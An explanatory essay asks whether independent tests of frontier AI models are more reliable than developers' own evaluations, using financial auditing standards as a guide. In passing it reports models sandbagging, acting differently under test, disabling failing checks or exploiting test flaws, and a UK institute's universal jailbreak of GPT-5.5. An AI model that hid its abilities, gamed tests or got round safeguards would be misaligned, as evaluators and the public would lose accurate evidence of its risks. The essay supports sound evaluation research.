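# Whether independent tests of AI models are more reliable than their developers' own evaluations

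## Who tests AI models and what they test

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outside organizations test many of the same models. The company often includes both sets of results in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

A company's staff might spend weeks testing whether its new model can meaningfully help anyone to make a biological weapon, with access to every version of the model. A non-profit might have four working days and be able only to put questions to the model and read the answers. If both report that the model cannot help, an outside reader has to judge how much each report is worth and whether the second adds anything to the first. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,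 SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release and got four. The voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this says that an independent test often needs at least 20.

A *developer evaluation* is a test that a model's developer designs, runs and reports itself. An *independent test* is designed, run and interpreted by a body that the developer neither owns nor governs. Many tests fall between the two. For instance, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that the company reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish.

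### Terms

A *model*, such as GPT-5, is a trained network that uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Companies save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*. The versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI gave outside laboratories to test before the launch were early checkpoints, so they may have differed from the version released to the public. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on chosen data. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its model whose weights anyone can download, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

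*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop misuse. They make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a tester who asks how to culture a dangerous virus and gets a refusal learns little about whether the model could explain it. Developers therefore also make *helpful-only* models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI gave a panel of biologists a helpful-only version of GPT-5, let them try their own scenarios from start to finish, and asked them to score how much it helped.

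Testers run every model through a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. A harness for a hacking test might let the model run a command, show it the error message and let it try again. Many models also write out their working before they answer, in text called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. If the trace shows the model recalling the right procedure and then withholding it, the tester knows that a blank answer was not a sign of ignorance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count detecting such withholding among the main uses of access to traces.

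*Elicitation* means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give on a task, through prompts, tools, compute or further training. It can take little effort, such as rewording a question that the model keeps misreading, or much more, such as fine-tuning the model on virology papers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets the target at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve the score, and that the right amount of effort remains an open question.

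### Four kinds of claim

The claim that a model is safe can mean at least four things, and a test of one may be irrelevant to the others.

A capability claim concerns what a model can do for someone who has its full cooperation, such as planning laboratory work with a virus or finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. A safeguard claim concerns whether the model's protections hold when someone tries to get round them. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, describes the two as successive stages. A company's own team checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the protections reduce the remaining risk enough. The two claims call for opposite set-ups. If a model scores zero on a virology exam because it refuses every question, the result is encouraging for the safeguard claim but hardly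 evidence for the capability claim, since the tester has measured the model's refusals and not its knowledge.

Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies, cuts corners, or does things nobody asked it to do. Knowing that a model can deceive doesn't tell us how often it will. Propensity is hard to test because a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal.

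Other claims are about how the company trains the model, where it uses the model internally, and whether its monitoring would catch an agent (a model that acts through tools with little supervision) while it is doing damage. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Testers need logs, documents and conversations with staff to answer these questions, because no amount of querying the finished model will answer them.

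### The testers and what they receive

The developer's own team has the most access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to open some of its internal resources to four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with the engineers responsible. The developer's staff routinely have all of these, along with helpful-only models and the freedom to fine-tune.

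Outside testers usually have much less access than developers. Charnock and colleagues sort outsiders' access to the model into three levels. Black-box access lets testers submit questions and read the outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, which lets them inspect the network's internal activity and fine-tune it. Outsiders often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category for material outside the running model (training data, source code, logs, helpful-only versions) and notes that third-party access is still at the developer's discretion.

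Government institutes tend to get better access than the average outside tester, at least to models with weakened safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, set up after the 2023 AI safety summit, tests the most advanced models for capability and risk of misuse. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give the center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

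Testers that are independent of developers can still be subject to political influence. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then dropped the request. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked the centre's officials for informal reports.

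Non-profits and small research organisations do much of the published testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how far models can act on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced twelve in partnership with the developer and the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involved. METR accepts access to models and free use of them, but no payment.

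Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, outside evaluations often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit, told NPR that testers often have only 10 to 14 days' notice. A few testers now get far more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

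Commercial firms work under contract, and the terms determine what they receive. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will evaluate models and run adversarial tests for Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for its evaluators. The lowest tier covers narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval before evaluators publish anything.

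Academics mostly have the same access as any customer, to the released product only, which makes it hard to measure a model's capability. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a public service can hide what the model can do, and that limits on query rates can leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics.

### Why a score is normally a lower bound

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test setup if it doesn't say how the model's abilities were elicited. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 30 of 100 hacking tasks with a plain prompt, but 45 with a harness that lets it run code and retry. The tester who got 30 would have made no mistake, but that score would understate the model's ability, and another tester might still reach 60.

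Put generally, let T be the set of methods that the tester tried and A the set that an attacker might try. If everything in T is also open to the attacker, then

best score over T ≤ best score over A

and the tester has found a floor under the model's capability, with no ceiling above it. (If the tester used something the attacker will never have, such as fine-tuning on weights that stay locked up, the score may overstate what that particular attacker could do.)

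This makes some results much easier to establish than others. An *existence finding* shows that a model can do something or that a safeguard can fail, and one sound success is enough to establish it. An *absence claim* holds that a model cannot do something or that a safeguard works, and failed attempts support it only to the extent that the attempts were good. When two testers use the same tasks, the higher score sets the minimum for the model's capability, leaving chance variation aside. If the developer gets 40 and the outsider gets 55, capability is at least 55. If the outsider gets 25 instead, capability is still at least 40.

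*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats even a developer's own capability result as a lower bound, because a third party with a better harness, more compute or different hunches about the model's strengths can get a higher score. It recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

Extra effort may not help if the model deliberately underperforms on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses sandbagging using a formal model of examiner and examinee. In this model, an examinee with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so testing behaviour cannot set an upper bound on ability unless the examinee cooperates. The theorem does not show how often real models sandbag, but anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is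 not hiding it.

Some scores come out too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, has published guidance for outside testers. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that models sometimes find solution files left in the test environment, look up answers online or disable the checks they are failing. A model may also have seen the questions in training. Testers can inflate a score themselves by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later report, so the guidance recommends holding back about 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final run. Scores can also come out too low, for instance when a faulty set-up serves a degraded version of the model. To catch this, the guidance recommends comparing early results with published scores, including the developer's, which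 means outside testers may check their work against the same figures they are trying to verify.

### The two positions

Those who put more weight on independent tests point to the developer's conflict of interest. A developer that wants to release a model needs its absence claims to stand, and it decides which tests to run, which runs to report and how to word the result, while an outsider has no launch to protect. Financial auditors similarly presume that evidence they obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence from the company under audit. Outsiders also bring methods and expertise that the developer may lack, and Charnock and colleagues add that a company cannot simply pick out its best runs when outsiders have stable access to the model. On this view, if outsiders elicit less from a model, the remedy is to give them more access, whereas better equipment cannot remove a developer's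 conflict of interest. The same reasoning casts doubt on tests that are only partly independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from a publisher that is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors may examine.

The argument for developer testing is that, if every score is a lower bound on what a model can do, the tester best able to draw out its capabilities gets closest to the truth, and that will usually be the company that built it. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, citing internal teams' deep knowledge of their systems. For gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI judged that worst-case fine-tuning required infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the major laboratories, so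 that an outside attempt would probably not have reached the worst case. It instead asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their comments. On this view, a weak outside test that finds nothing can do harm, because readers will take it as confirmation of a claim that it barely tested.

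## Why auditors trust evidence they obtain themselves

Financial auditors have to decide how far to believe a company about its own accounts, and their regulators have written standards on how to do it. Auditors of British companies follow *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) adapted from the international standard ISA 500. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

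Both standards list narrow generalisations about which evidence is more reliable. In an ordinary audit, these roughly amount to the presumption that the auditor's own evidence is more reliable than the company's, though neither standard states that as a general rule.

### Relevance and reliability

Under both standards, the quality of evidence depends on its relevance and its reliability. Evidence is relevant if it is logically connected to the claim the auditor is testing. Its reliability depends on its source, its nature and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it.

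The FRC illustrates relevance with the debts a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated these debts can check the ones recorded in its books. Even accurate entries won't help an auditor who suspects understatement, because the missing debts won't be among them. That auditor should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and the suppliers' own statements. Capability tests have a similar limit, since a score normally shows that a model can do at least that well but not how much better it could do.

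Relevance also depends on timing, according to the PCAOB, so a test of an early checkpoint may have limited relevance to the model that the public gets. The board's staff warn in *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, and vice versa. For example, an outside tester of a public chatbot may have no stake in the result, but the chatbot's refusals can make the score less relevant to what the model can do.

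The two standards have similar lists of generalisations about reliability:

- Evidence from an independent source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how it prepares and keeps the information.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Watching staff carry out a check is better than asking them whether they do.
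- Original documents are more reliable than copies.

The presumption draws on auditors' preferences for independent sources and for direct evidence, and evidence can satisfy one without the other. A letter from the company's bank comes from an independent source, but the auditor is still taking the bank's word. When an outside organisation tests a model itself, its evidence is both independent and direct. Someone who reads about that test in the developer's system card has only a second-hand account from the company whose model was tested.

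When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, PCAOB rules require the auditor to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed the information or the controls that should have prevented changes. If a third party supplies evidence with restrictions or disclaimers, the auditor must consider how far they reduce its reliability. By that standard, a reader has reason to ask what OpenAI changed when it reviewed and approved its outside assessors' reports.

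### The exceptions

The FRC calls its generalisations useful but "subject to important exceptions". For example, information from an independent source may be unreliable "if the source is not knowledgeable", and an expert who works for management may lack objectivity.

The PCAOB writes the exception about knowledge into its rule, under which evidence from "a knowledgeable source that is independent of the company" is more reliable. The British wording lets auditors presume that an independent source is more reliable unless they find that it lacks knowledge, while the American wording allows that presumption only if the source is knowledgeable. The American version suits AI testing better because it requires people to establish an outside tester's skill before relying on the result.

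An outside firm isn't always independent either. The FRC gives the example of an actuarial firm that publishes life expectancy tables for anyone to use. When a company uses those tables, the firm is an external source of information. But if the company hires the firm to value its pension promises, the firm is management's expert, and the auditor has to examine its objectivity. By the same reasoning, METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it produced with no company involved, have a stronger claim to independence than a commercial firm's work under contract to a developer.

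### The proposed revision of ISA 500

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500 and released a draft for consultation on August 5, 2026 (IAASB, 2026). It has not adopted the draft. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) gives December 15, 2026, as the deadline for responses, and *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (IAASB, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final version.

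The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarises the draft in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas the present standard only requires them to consider them. They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. They would also have to gather evidence about reliability, for example by testing the company's controls. The summary doesn't mention the old generalisations, so it is unclear whether they would remain as guidance.

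An earlier draft moved further away from the current standard's ranking of kinds of evidence. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces that draft, the IAASB's text of October 2022, which the new draft has replaced. Its passages on reliability used attributes and factors rather than a ranking, and whether the auditor had obtained the information directly was one of several factors. It defined a credible source as one that had the competence to produce the information to the required standard and that the auditor could trust. Under that definition a source would need both competence and trustworthiness, and the two would carry similar weight.

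The existing generalisations will remain in force for some time. The AUASB expects about 18 months between approval and application, so a standard approved at the end of 2027 would first cover accounting periods beginning around mid-2029.

### The argument behind the presumption

The standards state their generalisations without much argument. The reasoning that would justify an auditor's preference for their own evidence goes roughly like this:

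1. The company has an interest in the result.
2. The auditor has no interest in the result.
3. The auditor can observe the matter competently.
4. So the auditor's evidence is more reliable than the company's.

The conclusion compares two sources, so "competently" has to mean something like "about as well as the company could". If the company can observe the matter far better than the auditor can, the company's evidence may be more reliable despite its interest in the result. Accountants can usually ignore this complication, as two routine procedures show.

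Suppose a company claims to have £4 million in the bank. Its managers may want the balance to look large, perhaps to reassure a lender. The auditor writes to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. Ordinarily, neither the bank nor the auditor gains from a wrong figure. The company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to keep it happy, but the fee isn't supposed to depend on the balance. The bank knows the balance because it keeps the account, and the auditor needs no rare skill to read its reply.

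A confirmation can also support a claim that something doesn't exist. The FRC notes that auditors use confirmations to check that a company has no undisclosed side agreement with a customer, which works because a customer who had signed one would know. When a developer claims that its model cannot help someone make a weapon, nobody outside the company already knows whether that is true, so an outsider has to test the model to find out.

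A stock count relies more on observation. Suppose a company reports 10,000 crates in a warehouse. Its managers may want a high number, while the auditor has no preference. The auditor watches the staff count and inspects some of the crates. According to both standards, observation covers only the moment it takes place, and people may work differently when watched. The FRC adds that an inspection can show that stock exists without showing who owns it or what it is worth. Lack of skill is rarely the problem, though. A careless auditor may miss a crate or count one twice, but a second count will usually correct the error, and an expert's total should be close to a novice's.

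### Where the argument strains for AI tests

The premise that a company has an interest in the result holds at least as well for a test of a dangerous capability as for a stock count, because a developer with a model to release would like a low score. How much that interest affects what developers report is an empirical question.

The premise that the auditor has no interest in the result is only partly true of outside testers. They may want the developer to grant access again or renew a contract, and an alarming result may bring them attention. These interests are weaker or less direct than the developer's, and testers can reduce them, as METR does by refusing payment. Financial auditors have a similar problem, since their clients pay them.

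The argument is weaker when it comes to competence, because test results depend on how well the tester can draw out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. A developer's *elicitation advantage* is the extra performance it can get from its own model compared with an outsider.

A simple model shows when this advantage matters. Suppose the best possible method would get a model to solve C tasks out of a set. The developer's methods get a fraction *d* of that, and the outsider's methods get a fraction *o*. The developer then shades its reported score down by *s* tasks, for instance by leaving out its best runs. If neither tester overstates the model's ability, the outsider's figure is closer to the truth only when

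*o* × C > *d* × C − *s*

which is the same as

*s* > (*d* − *o*) × C

The outsider's figure is better only if the developer hides more successes than its elicitation advantage gives it. Suppose the best method would solve 80 tasks, the developer's methods solve 70 and the outsider's solve 45. The developer would have to hide more than 25 successes for the outsider's figure to be better. If the outsider could solve 65, hiding six would be enough. In a stock count, *d* and *o* are both close to 1, so almost any dishonesty by the company makes the auditor's count better. We can therefore apply the presumption to stock counts without considering skill, but not to tests of AI models.

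The outsider's lack of skill also biases the result in the developer's favour, because weak elicitation makes a dangerous capability look smaller. A careless stock count, by contrast, can come out too high or too low, and may well contradict a company that has inflated its figures. In an AI test, the two scores may agree because the developer held back its best runs and the outsider failed to get similar results. The FRC tells auditors that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than either item alone. Agreement between the scores adds that assurance only if the outside test had a real chance of contradicting the developer's.

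Auditors face a milder version of this problem. Asking a company's staff whether anything is wrong with the accounts may reveal an error, but the FRC warns that such questions alone ordinarily don't provide enough evidence that there is no material error. Under the PCAOB's standard, collecting more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for its poor quality. Similarly, if a model refuses every question, asking it ten thousand questions is little better than asking it a hundred.

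An outsider may fall short for reasons other than expertise. In its guidance on experts, the FRC distinguishes a person's level of expertise from their ability to use it in the circumstances, which may depend on time and resources. SecureBio's biologists could be as good as any at the developer and still have only four days with a model. More time and access would fix that, but they wouldn't be enough for an outsider who has never learned how to get the most out of a model.

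(A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour is a separate difficulty. It resembles the standards' warning about staff who know that an auditor is watching, but it affects the developer's tests as well, so it doesn't by itself favour either source.)

### How auditors handle specialist valuations

Some accounting figures depend heavily on skill. A company that has promised its workers pensions has to estimate what the pensions will cost, which depends on how long people live and how much less a payment in the distant future is worth than one today. The company holds the data and employs or hires an actuary to make the estimate, but the auditor usually isn't an actuary. Auditors face the same difficulty with engineering data and with securities not traded on an open market.

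When a company uses a specialist, the PCAOB has auditors examine the specialist and the work, rather than make an amateur estimate and prefer it because it is their own. They assess the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, and whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgment, for example through employment or a contract. They test whether the data the company supplied were accurate and complete. They also consider whether the important assumptions are reasonable, whether the methods are suitable, and whether the result fits the other evidence. If the result appears to contradict what the company claims, they investigate further.

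The PCAOB asks auditors for more persuasive evidence when the figure matters more to the audit, when the risk of error is higher, when the company has more power over its specialist, or when the specialist is less skilled. Auditors also have to consider whether they need their own specialist to evaluate the company's.

This is a better model for capability tests than the stock count. A developer's evaluation team is like a specialist on the company's payroll, skilled but employed by a company with a stake in the result. An outside reviewer could check which checkpoint the team tested, whether the report includes every run, and whether the team tried as hard as it claimed. The reviewer could also question assumptions, such as how much effort a motivated bad actor would make. OpenAI's outside reviewers for gpt-oss did this kind of work, and their comments led the company to change its fine-tuning.

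The comparison has a limit, though, because a capability score can't be recalculated from a list of assumptions as a valuation can. A payment of £100 million due in 20 years is worth about £38 million today at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and about £46 million at 4 per cent. An auditor who has never had to choose a discount rate can still see how much the choice matters, compare it with other companies' choices and redo the sum. But someone reviewing a capability score can read every prompt that the developer tried and still not know what a different prompt would have produced. The only way to find out is to try it, which takes the skill and access that the reviewer was short of.

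Auditors can also consider a specialist's professional standing. The FRC suggests asking whether an expert works under technical standards, belongs to a professional body or holds a licence. Model testers have some published guidance, such as the International Network's, but nothing as established as an actuary's qualification. Readers therefore have to judge a tester's skill from its methods and track record.

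### What is left of the presumption

When an outside tester can examine a matter about as well as the developer can, the tester's evidence deserves more trust by default, because the developer has more at stake in the answer.

Many questions about a developer's testing meet that condition. An outsider with the logs can check whether the company ran the tests it described, how many attempts it made and whether the reported score matches the transcripts. These checks are much more like counting crates than eliciting a capability. The standards also rank originals above copies, and raw transcripts are likewise better evidence than the developer's summary of them.

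The tester's skill also matters less when the finding is that a model can do something, because one valid demonstration is enough, even if the developer's larger team failed to get the same result.

An outside tester's finding that a model lacks an ability should be presumed more reliable than the developer's only if the tester was in a good position to detect that ability. The tester may have missed it if the model's refusals blocked the test, if the tester had much less time than the work needed, or if the tester got much lower scores than the developer on the same tasks. A reader should also give the result less weight if the developer could influence the tester's conclusions or edit them before publication, however skilled the tester was.

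Rebutting the presumption doesn't create one in the developer's favour. An auditor who relies on a company's own information must still evaluate whether it is accurate and complete. When evidence from two sources conflicts, both standards require the auditor to do more work to resolve the conflict, and neither source automatically prevails. A developer's low score may be the best available estimate because its team is the most skilled, but someone outside the company still needs to check how the team got it.

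An outsider who could not test a model adequately can report that. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A tester is in much the same position if the model refused most of the questions and the developer did not provide the helpful-only version the tester asked for. Reporting "we could not tell" would then be more accurate than "we found no dangerous capability", which would be true but misleading. The refusal of access may also be informative, since the FRC counts management's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence. However, a developer may have sound security reasons for keeping such a model in-house.

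## What developers can draw out of a model that outsiders cannot

A developer may get more out of its model than an outsider can, for several reasons. It has versions that never refuse requests, and it can train the model further. It may have a better harness, more computing power and more time. Its staff know how they trained the model and have worked with it longer than anyone else. An outsider with more access would gain some of these advantages, but others depend on skill or money.

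| Source of the advantage | What it does to a score | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Turns refusals into real attempts | Access |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Brings out an ability that prompts miss, and sometimes adds to it | Access and good examples; for the largest training runs, also scale |
| Harness | Gives the model memory, tools and retries | Mostly skill, with some advice from the developer |
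| Computing budget | Allows longer attempts and more of them | Money, or free use of the model |
| Time | Lets testers fix faults and try more methods | Earlier access |
| Knowledge of the training | Fits the test to the way the model learned to work, and exposes questions it has already seen | Documents and talks with staff |
| Experience with the model | Tells testers which prompts and settings suit it | Repeated testing |

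Researchers have measured only some of these effects. The measured gains range from undetectable to about 80 percentage points, so no single figure describes the elicitation advantage.

### Refusals

Testers normally score a refusal as a failure. Suppose a model would solve 60 out of 100 tasks if it attempted them all, but the public version refuses half of the tasks at random. The tester will see about 30 successes, and would see fewer if the model mostly refused the tasks it was good at.

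No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a helpful-only version adds to a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that refusals can lower scores but gives no figure. It asks testers to report how many of their samples were compromised by refusals. Readers could use that count to bound the score even without a helpful-only version. If a model solved 30 tasks out of 100 and refused 40, a fully cooperative version would have solved between 30 and 70 under the same conditions.

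Skilled outsiders can sometimes get past the refusals on their own. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, its experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack pattern that works across many prompts. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern throughout a conversation. According to OpenAI, the attack elicited prohibited material across the malicious requests the company had supplied. Few outside testers are likely to have that much expertise, and a helpful-only version would save testers the effort of finding a jailbreak.

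### Computing budget

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A tester who limits the number of tokens therefore limits how long the model can work on a task. OpenAI cites an institute test on a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. (OpenAI doesn't specify whether that is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.)

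The institute's researchers have also studied the effect across several fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than testers usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects. These averages are rough because the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

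Larger budgets barely raised scores on other tests. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose by 0.3 points, probably because testers already give it a large budget. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, also rose by only 0.3 points, even though the budget went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. A small budget therefore suggests that a score might be too low, but doesn't prove it.

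The researchers also let the models submit more than one answer, which raised scores on all five main tests by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it wasn't. Whether the larger figure is relevant depends on the danger. Hackers often get this feedback from the attempt itself, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may wait much longer to learn that the advice was wrong.

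Outsiders who keep the same token budget from year to year may also miss more of what models can do as the models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving with more tokens. In a separate set of hacking tasks, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

### Harnesses and the ARC-AGI-3 result

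The largest measured gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, which scores models on how efficiently they play compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for the same model in two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary (*compaction*).

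Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features, but these scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, OpenAI's features raised the score by 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%. At the low setting, they raised it by 80 points, from 17.5% to 98.0%.

More computing power doesn't explain the difference. At the maximum setting, the run with OpenAI's features cost about $17,000, while the standard run cost about $26,000. (Either sum could be a lot for a small non-profit, which is one reason why free use of a model matters.)

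OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. But OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. When its staff turned both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

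OpenAI's staff had an advantage here because they knew how the company had trained the model and could see what the harness was taking away. They didn't need privileged access to fix it, because both features are available to any customer. Outsiders could have used them too if they had known how much the features mattered. Outsiders can also build strong harnesses for models they didn't make. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

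OpenAI describes a similar effect on its own cyber ranges, where GPT-5.5 did better with compaction as the tasks got longer. The company now asks outside testers who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, reasoning that users are likely to work with the models that way.

A developer's own harness isn't always better, though. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose harnesses with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference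 was statistically significant.

METR considered whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but quadrupling the token budget hardly changed the preliminary result. Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively, while METR's tests run unattended. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work for a user who wasn't there. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within their earlier margins of error after METR moved to new testing software. METR changed its tasks at the same time, so this is only weak evidence about the software.

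The ARC-AGI-3 and METR results are compatible if a harness lowers performance a lot when it removes something the model relies on, while further refinements add much less. In that case, an outsider with a competent general harness may measure nearly the same performance as the developer. But the outsider may not know when a change in the developer's training has made that harness unsuitable. METR's comparison used models from 2025, so it can't rule out a larger gap for newer ones.

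### Why the higher score may be harder to compare

A score from a provider's own harness can be better evidence of what a model can do, but it can also be less reliable for comparing that model with others. After Astra's launch, many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% on its provider's harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. That gap is 92 points, but it is 55 when both models use the standard harness.

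If every developer supplied its own harness, a ranking of models would partly reflect how well the harnesses were engineered. A harness might also supply some of the ability that the test was supposed to measure in the model. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning tools. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

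OpenAI recommends that testers use the strongest credible set-up a capable user could put together when they want to find out whether a model can do something. It recommends comparing models with fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and with either one shared harness or a set chosen in advance. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

For a dangerous capability, the higher figure is still a lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the successes are real. An attacker could have used the same features in Astra's case, since they were available to any customer.

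Models sometimes pass tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had passed some of the tasks this way. OpenAI notes that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those runs. A developer that reports a higher score than an outsider should therefore show that it checked for such exploits.

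### Fine-tuning and deliberately hidden abilities

Comparing two harnesses shows which one reveals more of a model's ability, but not how much both miss. To measure that, researchers have hidden a known ability in a model and then tried to recover it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this in three steps:

1. They collected answers from a strong model and from a much weaker one.
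2. They trained a copy of the strong model to give the good answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak answers when it didn't.
3. They tried to recover the good performance without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

Fine-tuning on one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject often recovered hidden performance in others as well.

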